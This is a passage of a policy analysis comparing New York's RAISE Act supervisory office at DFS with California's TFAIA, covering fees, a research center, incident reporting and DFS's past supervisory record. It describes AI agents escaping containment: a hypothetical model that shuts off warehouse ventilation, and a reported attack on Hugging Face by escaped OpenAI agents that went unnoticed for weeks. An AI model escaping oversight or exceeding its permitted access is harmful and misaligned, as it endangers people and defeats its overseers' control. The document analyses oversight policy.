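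Section 206 also sets a payment timetable, which the Act lacks. Financial firms normally pay an estimated bill in quarterly installments and settle the difference once DFS knows its actual costs. If a firm is more than thirty days late, the superintendent can suspend its license, which normally lapses if the firm still hasn't paid ninety days after the notice of suspension. AI developers hold no license that DIGIT could suspend for late payment.

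### An example with invented figures

Suppose that the Act covers three large developers, A, B and C, that administering it costs $6 million a year, and that DFS splits the cost among them in proportion to revenue. All figures here are invented. The table shows each company's share at the start, if a fourth developer joins, and if A leaves the original three.

| Developer | Invented annual revenue | Share at the start | Share if D joins | Share if A leaves |
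|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $3.6 million | $3 million | None |
| B | $15 billion | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| C | $5 billion | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| D | $10 billion | None | $1 million | None |
| Total | | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

At the start, the three companies have combined revenue of $50 billion. A earns 60% of it and pays 60% of the cost. When D joins, combined revenue rises to $60 billion and everyone else's share falls by a sixth. If A leaves instead, only $20 billion of revenue remains, and B and C each pay two and a half times as much as before, although their own revenue has not changed.

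With equal shares, each company would pay $2 million at the start, $1.5 million after D joined, or $3 million after A left. C would much prefer shares based on revenue and A would prefer equal shares, so any rule DFS proposes is likely to divide the industry.

The example assumes that the total cost stays the same, but in practice D would bring more filings to read. Under the revenue method, the other three would still pay less than before as long as D added less than $1.2 million to the cost. Registered developers therefore have a small financial reason to tell DIGIT about a rival that should have registered and hasn't.

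A company could leave the group because its revenue fell to $500 million or less, or because it stopped developing, deploying and operating frontier models in New York. The Act does not cover a company that leaves partway through a year. DFS could follow its practice with financial firms and correct the estimates at the end of the year.

### The research center at Binghamton

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) may give DIGIT access to more technical knowledge than its own staff will have. Hochul announced the center on 21 January 2026, with $30 million from donors and $25 million in capital funding from the State University of New York (SUNY), according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton University graduate and co-founder of Bloomberg LP, led the donors. He also chairs the board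 of Empire AI, the research consortium that the RAISE Act exempts.

The January announcement presents the center as a place for technical research on trustworthy AI, "particularly in public sector applications", and does not mention DIGIT or the RAISE Act. By the formal launch on 10 November, the center had gained a role in overseeing AI companies. It would conduct "independent" tests of frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*) and work with DIGIT to review safety frameworks.

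More than 80 scientists will take part while remaining at their own institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). They will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative. Their subjects include the security of AI hardware, the behavior of systems that act on their own, biosecurity, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. These subjects are much closer to the Act's list of catastrophic risks than anything in DIGIT's job advertisements.

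The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. In January, SUNY had promised an immediate national search for leaders, but ten months later the center still had temporary ones, both with demanding jobs elsewhere. Many of the 80 scientists will also have other research and teaching, so it is hard to tell from their number how many hours anyone will spend on a company's framework.

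A review could still be valuable. Suppose a framework promises to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but the planned test consists of textbook questions. A biosecurity researcher could explain why the results would reveal little about the danger, though the company would not have to change the test. A review that found one of the ten required subjects missing would have more legal weight, because the attorney general could sue over the omission.

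### What the center has a right to see

The RAISE Act does not mention the center and gives it no right to information from developers. Its scientists can read published frameworks and transparency reports, and they can test any model that a company offers to the public. They would need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards removed. Hochul said at the launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word", but the center may have little besides the companies' own statements about the models they use internally.

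DIGIT may send some of the confidential reports it receives to "other governmental entities", which might include Binghamton because it is a campus of the state university. The phrase would not obviously cover the center's co-directors at Cornell and Columbia, which are private universities. DIGIT might be able to solve this problem by hiring individual scientists as contractors bound by confidentiality, since, according to the operations advertisement, the team is expected to use contractors.

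Even that would not give the center unredacted frameworks or access to models, because DIGIT has no express right to either. The most direct remedy would be a law requiring developers to let approved researchers test their models. Without one, the companies most confident in their models will probably be the most willing to cooperate, and the center will learn least about the others.

### Is the office independent of the companies?

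An office funded by fees from a few companies may become reluctant to upset them. In the invented example, company A pays 60% of the budget, so its departure would more than double the remaining companies' bills. They might then press the governor for a smaller office. Relying on outside scientists adds to this risk, because academic AI researchers often want access to companies' models, computing power or research grants, and some may hope to work for the companies later. If DIGIT has few in-house experts, it will struggle to notice when a reviewer has been too lenient.

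The fees are a weak reason to expect leniency from DIGIT. Developers must pay whether or not they like the office, and the total depends on what the work costs, so DIGIT earns nothing by being lenient. A company could threaten to leave New York, but it is unlikely to do so over the fee, which in the example is about 0.01% of A's revenue. DFS faces a more serious version of this problem with banks, which can switch from a state charter to a federal one and stop paying its fees.

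Fees also protect the office from some budget cuts. Because developers cover DIGIT's cost, a governor facing a deficit would save the state almost nothing by shrinking it. If taxpayers funded it, its small size and few visible successes would make it easy to cut.

The protection is only partial. New York's constitution does not let an agency spend money, including fees, unless the legislature has appropriated it. According to the advertisements for the two assistant director posts, the governor's appointments office and the state's budget division must also approve each appointment. A governor who wanted a weaker office could leave its posts empty, which would also lower the developers' bills.

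The office is more exposed to pressure from the governor than from the companies. Both assistant directors will serve "at the pleasure of the appointing authority", so they can lose their jobs without a finding of misconduct. The governor also chooses the superintendent. The state Senate confirmed Asrow's predecessor, Adrienne Harris (Araullo, *Kaitlin Asrow appointed acting superintendent as Adrienne Harris set to exit*), but Asrow is still only acting superintendent. Governor Hochul has vocally supported AI oversight since the Act was signed. A later governor who took the industry's side could change the office's direction without amending the Act.

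Conflicts of interest at the research center would be easier to deal with. DIGIT could bar scientists from reviewing a framework if they had recently received money from the company that wrote it. The center could publish its reviews so that other experts could criticize them, name all its donors, and disclose any large stakes those donors hold in AI developers. SUNY's announcement names Secunda but describes the rest only as a "group of donors".

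## How does California's arrangement differ?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) puts almost the same duties on almost the same companies as the RAISE Act, but it created no office like DIGIT. An emergency agency receives developers' reports, a technology department advises the legislature on definitions, and the attorney general brings lawsuits. The TFAIA has been in force for nearly a year, since 1 January 2026. The most serious known incident in that time, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell outside its reporting rules.

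### Who does what under the TFAIA

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers submit both through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also use the portal to report incidents.

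Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, as DIGIT must, but it has less control over what it receives. The two states' requirements for internal-use summaries differ in one respect, although *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes them as matching. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement in New York, but in California it can choose any "reasonable schedule" and need only inform Cal OES in writing. Under the TFAIA, Cal OES can make rules only to let developers follow a federal reporting standard in place of the state's. It cannot charge developers a fee or fine them.

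Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek the TFAIA's penalties, on the same grounds as in New York. California's arrangement is therefore an "attorney-general model" of enforcement, but the label is incomplete for reporting, because the attorney general may not learn of an incident unless Cal OES passes the report on.

The label would have fitted an earlier draft of California's bill better. In mid-2025, the bill had the attorney general run the incident-reporting system and update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill gave the reporting system to the emergency agency and left the Department of Technology to offer guidance on definitions. In both California and New York, the bill first sent incident reports to the official who could sue over them, but later versions sent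 them to someone else.

The label also makes the contrast with New York look bigger than it is. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the state's attorney general brings the cases that carry the larger penalties. A company that lied about following its safety framework would face the same kind of lawsuit in either state.

The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions need review because a fixed computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. It can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the law. DIGIT may also recommend changes,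 but its first report is not due until 2028.

### What Cal OES can pass on

The TFAIA lets Cal OES send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. DIGIT can share reports with agencies in other states, so New York could send a report to California more easily than California could send one to New York.

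California's list also leaves out the internal-use summaries. Cal OES might have some general authority to show one to the attorney general, but the TFAIA does not expressly grant it and requires Cal OES to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. If a company's confidential summary contradicted its published transparency report, DIGIT could tell New York's attorney general, while a Cal OES official would first have to ask a lawyer whether the summary could be shared outside the agency.

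New York's public records exemption cites the wrong section for internal-use summaries. In California's TFAIA, the duty to send these summaries is in the transparency section, which California's exemption correctly cites. New York's drafters moved the duty to the reporting section but kept the old cross-reference.

### The two laws compared

| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (TFAIA) |
|---|---|---|
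| In force | From 1 January 2027 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Registration | Large developers file a disclosure statement with DIGIT | None |
| Ownership disclosure | Yes, in the disclosure statement | None |
| Fees | Large developers share the cost of administering the Act | None |
| Rulemaking | DIGIT can write rules to implement the Act and may consider more reporting duties | Cal OES can only designate federal reporting standards |
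| Who receives incident reports | DIGIT | Cal OES |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Penalties sought by the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Penalties imposed by the agency | $1,000 a day for registration failures | None |
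| Whistleblower protection | No special provision | Special protection for employees who work on serious risks |
| Public reports | List of registered developers; yearly report to state leaders from 2028, with anonymized incident information | Yearly reports to the legislature from 2027 on incidents, employee complaints and definitions |

The laws also differ in reach. Cooley notes that the TFAIA has no express territorial limit, although California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside the state. The TFAIA also has no exemption for universities.

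New York's law is stricter in most rows of the table, but California's clearly protects whistleblowers better. A frontier developer in California may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the TFAIA. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

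An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. The court can award attorney's fees, which makes it easier for employees to find a lawyer.

The main limit is that a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would qualify, but an engineer who noticed a problem while working on a model's speed might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In New York, all employees of AI companies have to rely on a general law, Section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects workers who report illegal or dangerous practices, but it was not written for AI companies and does not require an anonymous channel.

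### One incident in both states

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model at its offices in San Francisco and New York City. The model escapes its test environment and shuts off the ventilation at a chemical warehouse, sending two workers to the hospital. This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident under both laws.

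| Date | What happens | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The workers are hurt; the developer does not yet know why | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Tuesday 2 March, 10 a.m. | Engineers find convincing evidence that their model did it, and copies are still running | The 72 hours begin | The 15 days probably begin |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10 a.m. | The danger is imminent, so the developer must have warned an authority such as the police | DIGIT may not have heard | Cal OES may not have heard |
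| Friday 5 March, 10 a.m. | First state report due | DIGIT learns the date, the basic facts and that the model was in internal use | Nothing due |
| Monday 8 March | The developer confirms the cause and finds that staff skipped a containment check promised in its safety framework | An update is optional | An update is optional |
| Wednesday 17 March | Second state report due | Nothing further due | Cal OES learns roughly what DIGIT learned on 5 March |
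| 1 January 2028 | Yearly reports due | State leaders receive anonymized information | The legislature and governor receive anonymized information |

The gap could widen because the two deadlines are worded differently. New York's runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only on 8 March, when it confirmed the cause. Its report to Cal OES would then be due on 23 March. The argument is weak, since engineers with convincing evidence have arguably discovered the incident already, but New York's wording doesn't allow it at all.

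In the first few days, the police can do more than either state agency, because they can warn the warehouse and open a criminal investigation. DIGIT cannot order the developer to shut the model down, but it can call the developer's registered contact, and DFS could warn banks if the model might attack them next. DFS can also alert New York's attorney general and Cal OES on 5 March, so California's emergency agency might first hear of the incident from a financial regulator in New York. Cal OES has the later reporting deadline, which is odd because it is better equipped than DFS to respond to a disaster.

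Under both states' laws, the developer can be fined for skipping the containment check, which broke its own framework, but not merely because its model injured someone. Each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. But the developer does not have to mention the check in either incident report, so both attorneys general would need another way to find out about it. An employee on the containment team who told Bonta's office would have the TFAIA's special protection. In New York, the employee could use the attorney general's whistleblower portal but would have to rely on the general law against retaliation.

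If the developer had hidden the incident altogether, both attorneys general could sue over the missing reports.

### California's first year: an allegation against OpenAI

The public does not know whether any critical safety incidents have been reported to Cal OES in 2026, or how many. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

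The published frameworks are easier to track. The law made previously voluntary promises binding. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

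OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, Fortune reported.

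A representative of the attorney general told Fortune that the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". By early December, no finding, penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have become public. The attorney general could have investigated privately, or could have decided that an ambiguous promise was a poor basis for a first case, so the lack of public action does not clear OpenAI. It also leaves everyone outside the state government without knowledge of how California interprets an unclear framework.

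Bonta was meanwhile adding expertise to his staff. In an interview with Reuters that month, he described a new AI accountability program and an investigation of xAI, whose chatbot had produced sexualized images of people without their consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The Standard's version of the story adds that the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products, after Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Like New York's ASSET Unit, the accountability program covers much more than catastrophic risk.

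### The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits

The attack on Hugging Face in July triggered no duty to report under the TFAIA, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays reporting by Politico. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the TFAIA, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's law uses the same definitions, which suggests that a similar attack in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

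In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which The Next Web noted might be too late.

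Bonta did not need a new law to investigate. His office opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, he said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had already issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama is not among the three states AEI lists as having frontier AI laws, so a state evidently does not need such a law to demand records after an attack.

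California sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta's office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not the TFAIA.

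The older laws do not require an injury or a billion dollars in damage, and they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas the TFAIA provides only for fines. The unfair competition law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. That law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of the TFAIA could support a claim under it. The RAISE Act, like the TFAIA, preserves remedies under existing law, so New York's attorney general could try a similar approach.

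The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources, and that the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Four nonprofit groups filed their own suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar events. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the TFAIA, but private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can sue under the unfair competition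 law. The groups may find it hard to show such a loss, since the victims they describe are mostly public bodies and other companies.

By early December, California did not appear to have announced any penalty under the TFAIA itself, but the state was already moving beyond disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies in September to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. In November, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

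### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois has chosen a third arrangement. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines requirements similar to California's with independent audits of safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE bill in June 2025. An auditor can do some of a supervisor's work by comparing a company's conduct with its framework before anything goes wrong, without the state having to hire its own experts. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company may be reluctant to criticize it. Since the largest developers operate in all three states, New York may benefit from the Illinois audits anyway. DIGIT could consider requiring developers to send it a copy of any audit report they must commission elsewhere.

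### Would a supervisor find problems earlier?

The best evidence from California's first year in favor of supervision is the claim that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. An examiner with access to the company's logs might have asked why agents were using computers they should not have been able to reach. The attorney general sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit of this size but too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

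But DIGIT would not have had the logs either. It would have had OpenAI's summary of risk from internal use, and if the complaint is right, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped. A supervisor that depends on a company's filings will usually miss what the company misses. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because no deadline can start until the developer has some idea of what has happened.

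*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve other contributors, describes the logic of the TFAIA as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. The statute provides for much more trust than verification. Cal OES has no express right to inspect a model or see an unredacted framework, and the report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cal OES has begun to acquire expertise, since one of the report's contributors now works there.

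The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex makes a better case for DIGIT, because it was about what a public document meant. A supervisor could have read the framework in January and, in a few letters, asked OpenAI which models the safeguards covered and pressed for clearer wording before the release. DIGIT cannot force a company to answer an informal question, but it could probably write a rule on how precisely a framework must describe when a safeguard applies. California's attorney general can settle the question only by suing, and OpenAI would have replaced the model several times before a court decided what the wording meant.

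The case for relying on lawsuits is that they cost little when companies behave well. California needs no registration system or fees, and its officials do not have to judge a company's technical choices. The ban on false statements gives a company a reason to check its public claims even if no official reads them. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against technical standards, but a weaker one against a supervisor who asks questions and can easily change them.

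Lawsuits can also be far more intrusive than a supervisor's letter. A company that receives a subpoena may have to hand over thousands of internal messages and let lawyers question its engineers under oath, so the savings depend on cases being rare.

The bigger difficulty is detection, because an attorney general can sue over a false statement only after learning that it is false. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but when a company leaves a dangerous result out of a transparency report, there is no victim to complain. California tries to solve this by protecting employees who know about the result. New York has companies send regular filings to an office that can compare them with what the companies publish. A company could defeat New York's method by lying consistently in both, and California's method fails if no employee is willing to risk reporting the result.

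The two methods would work better together, and New York could add California's protections for employees without changing DIGIT. On balance, having a supervisor as well as an attorney general is worth the modest cost, mainly because a supervisor can get vague frameworks fixed before the vagueness causes problems. DIGIT's advantage is smaller for incidents, because unless it uses its rulemaking power to require follow-up information, it will receive much the same short report as Cal OES, twelve days sooner.

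## Is a financial regulator suited to this work?

DFS has a mixed record with fast-moving companies. It took nearly three years to issue its first five licenses to virtual-currency firms, and in March 2023 it closed Signature Bank, whose main weakness examiners had been reporting since 2018. DFS staff found serious problems in both industries, but often late, partly because the department had too few specialists. They also relied on examination powers that DIGIT lacks, so the office's prospects may be worse than this record suggests.

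### The BitLicense

In June 2015 DFS finalized rules that require companies to get a license, known as the BitLicense, to hold virtual currency for New York customers or exchange it for dollars. It acted after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoin, according to Fortune's *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016). DFS was then in roughly the position DIGIT is in now, with a new technology to oversee and few potential hires who understood both the technology and regulation.

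Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who developed the rules, left just after they came into force, and some of the senior staff who knew them best soon followed. By early 2016 DFS had issued one license while as many as 21 start-ups waited, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Startups Stuck in Limbo as BitLicense Process Drags On*. By the end of October 2016 it had issued two licenses and denied four applications, and fifteen were still pending. Lawsky's successor, Maria Vullo, told Reuters that the reviews had to be thorough because the firms handled real money.

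DFS granted the fifth BitLicense to Genesis Global Trading in May 2018. Genesis had applied in August 2015, according to *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018). Japan, which began licensing exchanges in April 2017, had issued sixteen licenses by the start of 2018. The payments company BitPay sent DFS what it thought were its last documents, heard nothing before the financial quarter ended, and had to submit its paperwork again.

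The exchanges Kraken and ShapeShift pulled out of New York rather than apply for a BitLicense, and in 2016 the lawyer Marco Santori said that at least fifteen firms were avoiding the state. ShapeShift's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure". He also objected to collecting customers' personal information, so a faster process might not have kept ShapeShift in the state. The complaint from Arnold Spencer, general counsel of the bitcoin ATM operator Coinsource, is more convincing. Spencer did not object to any single thing DFS asked for and thought its staff were working very hard, but said they could use more resources.

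Licensing sped up when DFS hired more people. It issued one license in 2021. The next year Adrienne Harris, who headed DFS from 2021 to 2025, set out to triple the virtual-currency team, and by May DFS had issued three more, according to The Block's *DFS chief Adrienne Harris explains how*. Three is a small number, and Harris had also clarified which applications DFS would treat as incomplete, so hiring may not fully explain the increase. By then 22 firms held the license. Another, Xapo, had given up its license that January and left the state. Harris pointed out that New York companies had attracted almost half of the previous year's venture capital investment in crypto, which makes it hard to believe that the BitLicense drove the industry away. The scheme is still running, and the trading firm B2C2 received a license in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense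 to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026).

DIGIT has an advantage that the virtual-currency team lacked, because the RAISE Act provides for fees from the start. In 2015 the Financial Services Law did not let DFS charge BitLicense firms for their supervision, according to Markets Media, and DFS adopted a rule on those charges only in April 2023 (Giles 2023, *NY Banking Brief*). But money would not have stopped Lawsky's experts from leaving, and an office with one publicly named full-time employee is even more vulnerable to a departure.

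When DFS was slow to process BitLicense applications, the companies waiting for approval complained to reporters and politicians until DFS hired more staff. An AI developer, however, registers without needing approval and can release its models whether or not anyone at DIGIT has read its safety framework. If DIGIT fell a year behind, no developer would have a reason to complain, and the public would probably not know.

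### What DFS found at the firms it licensed

In January 2024 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the BitLicense program covering July 2018 to July 2023. It found "limited assurance" that DFS was overseeing the program adequately, according to Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator ‘needs to do more’*. Two of the eight applicants in the auditors' sample had not completed the fingerprinting that DFS uses for background checks. DFS was supposed to examine each firm's financial condition every other year but on average left three years between examinations, CoinGeek reports. In one case it granted a license four years after the applicant submitted its assessment of money-laundering risk. A risk assessment that old from an AI developer would describe models the company had long since replaced.

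DFS replied that the problems predated Harris and that it had already dealt with them. That is partly fair, since more than half of the audit period came before Harris took over in September 2021. The auditors answered that several issues remained, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024).

The first penalty under the BitLicense came seven years after the rules, when Robinhood Crypto settled with DFS in August 2022, as Steptoe notes. Larger and smaller cases followed, as described in White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $8 million settlement with Genesis Global Trading* (2024) and Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures* (2025). Paxos, the last company in the table, holds a DFS trust charter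 instead of a BitLicense.

| Company | Settlement | Terms | Main findings by DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Crypto | August 2022 | $30 million penalty | Violations of money-laundering and cybersecurity rules and of an agreement with DFS |
| Coinbase | January 2023 | $50 million penalty; at least $50 million to spend on compliance | More than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about customers' transactions; a late incident report |
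| Genesis Global Trading | January 2024 | $8 million penalty; surrender of its license | Failure to maintain an effective compliance program |
| Paxos | August 2025 | $26.5 million penalty; at least $22 million to spend on compliance | Too much trust in assurances from its partner Binance |

The most instructive case is Coinbase, which got its license in January 2017. A routine DFS examination in 2020 found weaknesses in how the company checked customers and monitored transactions. DFS made Coinbase hire an outside consultant, and Coinbase promised to improve. But the company was growing quickly, and by late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. It brought in more than 1,000 contractors to clear them. Three of those contractors together handled about 73,000 alerts, and over half of that work failed a quality check.

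Supervision worked here in that DFS started from a routine examination rather than having to wait for a scandal. It was also slow, since the backlog built up after the examiners had reported. DFS then learned how bad the backlog was by investigating and placing a monitor in the company. DIGIT can do neither under the RAISE Act. With only a written summary from Coinbase, it might have read that the company had assigned 1,000 people to the problem and concluded that it was under control.

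The same settlement shows that a deadline alone does not ensure prompt reporting. In 2021 a phishing scam gave criminals access to the accounts of about 6,000 Coinbase customers. The cybersecurity regulation required Coinbase to tell DFS within 72 hours, but the company took five months. The RAISE Act will also give AI developers 72 hours to report incidents.

Fortune (2024) judges the program more favorably, saying that DFS has "largely managed to prevent the collapses endemic to the crypto industry" by supervising its licensees. This is probably right, but DFS can't take all the credit. Firms with weak finances could avoid New York and serve customers in other states, so the licensees were likely sounder than average. Affiliates of licensees also failed, as when the group that Genesis belonged to went into bankruptcy in January 2023.

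New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was less impressed with DFS's supervision. Her office took action against two BitLicense holders, Gemini and Coin Cafe, and in May 2023 she proposed a law that would have given the attorney general jurisdiction over more of the crypto industry. She may therefore be quick to ask what DIGIT has received from AI developers.

### Signature Bank

Signature was a commercial bank with a New York charter, which DFS examined jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Its assets grew from $51 billion at the end of 2019 to $118 billion two years later. Most of the money came from deposits too large for federal insurance to cover in full. Customers with uninsured deposits have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble, so the bank needed plenty of liquidity, meaning cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash.

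Harris (2023), in *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris*, told a US Senate committee that examiners had found in their 2018 report that the bank was breaching liquidity limits set by its own board. In 2019 the examiners lowered its liquidity rating to "less than satisfactory" and made eighteen recommendations. They pressed the bank again in their 2020 and 2021 reports, but many of the problems remained when it failed.

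Signature Bank's customers withdrew $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, on Friday 10 March 2023. Another crypto-friendly bank had announced on Wednesday that it was closing, and Silicon Valley Bank had failed hours before the withdrawals. DFS spent the weekend trying to find out whether Signature could open on Monday. Executives claimed the bank had more than $5 billion in securities to borrow against, then cut the figure to $900 million in a phone call on Saturday night without explaining why. By Sunday the bank could be sure of $4.27 billion to meet known withdrawals of at least $7.4 billion. DFS took possession of it that evening and appointed the FDIC to wind it up. The estimated loss to the federal deposit insurance fund was about $2.4 billion, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York*.

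Harris had DFS's own lawyers review its supervision of Signature Bank, and DFS published the result on 28 April. The review found that examiners had identified the bank's problems, but that DFS had been slow to issue its findings and may not have escalated its concerns properly, according to bankregblog's *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*. DFS was still writing up its latest review of the bank's liquidity when it seized the bank, Axios reports in *Signature Bank had liquidity problems years before collapse, regulator says* (2023). The lawyers recommended a larger pool of examiners so that DFS could report on examinations sooner. They also recommended clear procedures for banks that leave the same fault uncorrected, Giles notes.

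The review blamed part of the delay on "a long-running failure to maintain adequate staffing levels". DFS had hired no new class of financial examiners from 2018 until Harris's tenure. Federal regulators, who compete for the same people, paid 30% to 50% more for similar jobs. The shortages had been chronic since the state created DFS in 2011, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Faces Pay Gap Challenges in Bolstering Bank Examination Staff* (2023).

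The department had an obvious reason to blame old budgets and former leaders when it reviewed itself, but the comptroller's auditors found similar delays in the virtual-currency program, which makes the explanation easier to believe. The FDIC, which pays higher salaries, was also slow. According to bankregblog, it took until mid-December 2022 to send findings dating from the end of 2021 to Signature Bank.

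Better staffing might not have saved the bank. Harris told the senators that it was unclear whether Signature could have survived the run even with more liquidity. The more useful lesson for AI is that examiners knew about the weakness for more than four years and could not get a fast-growing company to fix it. DIGIT would have the same difficulty, with fewer ways to apply pressure. If a developer kept exceeding the risk limits in its own safety framework, DIGIT could write to the company and then refer the matter to the attorney general, but it could not lower a rating or put a formal demand before the board.

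DFS did make good use of its broad remit that weekend. Signature said that a virtual-currency company was about to deposit $5 billion. DFS also regulated that company, so it asked the company and learned that the real amount was about half that and could not arrive before Tuesday. A regulator that oversaw only banks would have had more trouble checking.

### The case for DFS

DFS already receives confidential records from large companies that are reluctant to share them. Its staff know how to store such records, question a company's lawyers and run a hearing. A new agency would have to learn this while reading its first safety frameworks. But that experience doesn't help them judge whether a test of a model was any good. The homeland security division, which the June 2025 bill would have used, also handles sensitive information.

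DFS also has experience tailoring its demands to individual firms. Harris told The Block that good companies want regulation, including the "bespoke supervisory requirements" that DFS sets for each of them. That approach would suit frontier AI, where a handful of developers work in different ways. But DFS could impose those requirements because it controlled the licenses. Robinhood, for example, accepted a supervisory agreement as a condition of its license. DIGIT would have to persuade a developer to sign a similar agreement voluntarily.

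DFS's experience with cyber incidents carries over more directly. It knows from cases like Coinbase's that companies report late and that their first account may be incomplete. A cyberattack by an AI model would leave much of the same evidence as one by a criminal gang. This experience would help little if a model had explained how to grow a dangerous virus.

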